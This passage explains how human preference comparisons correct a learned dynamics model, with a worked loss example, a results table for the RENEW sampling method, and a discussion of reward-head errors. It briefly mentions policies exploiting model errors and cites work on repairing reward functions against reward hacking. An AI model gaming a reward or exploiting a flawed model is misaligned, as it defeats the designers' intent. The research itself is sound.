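$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}} .$$

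Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a cup resting on the tray and 0.6 to the cup sinking through it. For a single step, the formula gives a probability of 0.2/(0.2+0.6), or 0.25, that the person chooses the resting cup. If the person does choose it, the loss is 1.39, and training raises the resting cup's probability relative to the sinking cup's.

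RENEW draws starting states in proportion to the disagreement within an ensemble of dynamics models, because most comparisons would otherwise be wasted on transitions that the model already predicts well. It recalculates the disagreement after each round of corrections. The table compares this with drawing starting states uniformly. The first four rows come from Jumanji, a collection of small puzzles and games, and the last two from classic control problems with a car on a hill and a two-link pendulum.

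| Test | Comparisons | Before correction | Uniform choice | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle, 3×3, error | 100,000 | 1.320 | 0.419 | 0.207 |
| Sokoban, error | 100,000 | 0.0377 | 0.0428 | 0.0257 |
| Maze, 10×10, accuracy | 1,600 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| Maze, 20×20, accuracy | 1,600 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| Mountain Car, error | 100,000 | 0.0162 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 |
| Acrobot, error | 100,000 | 39.48 | 15.09 | 18.59 |

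In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, uniformly chosen comparisons made the model worse, apparently by overwriting correct predictions, while RENEW avoided this problem. In the two control problems, uniform choice did better than RENEW. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that ensemble disagreement is a less reliable sign of error when states are continuous, as they are for a robot arm.

A program that knew the true next state, rather than a person, judged which of two single-step predictions was closer to it. Even with these error-free labels, a Sokoban model trained from scratch needed a million comparisons to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. The corrected models had smaller prediction errors, but the researchers did not train a policy in them, so they did not test whether a policy would find less to exploit.

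RENEW does not correct a reward head's errors. A cup leaning on the rim is physically plausible, so a person has no reason to reject a rollout that ends with one. The reward head may even need retraining if RENEW's other corrections change the latent states it takes as input.

Sim-OPRL, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues discuss, collects preferences between imagined rollouts, learns a reward model from them and leaves the dynamics model unchanged. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to correct a hand-written reward function, though its method is not specific to robots. For the cup task, an annotator could label whether the motion in each imagined rollout is physically possible and, if so, whether the cup ends up standing on the tray. The first label would correct the dynamics model, and the second would correct the reward head.
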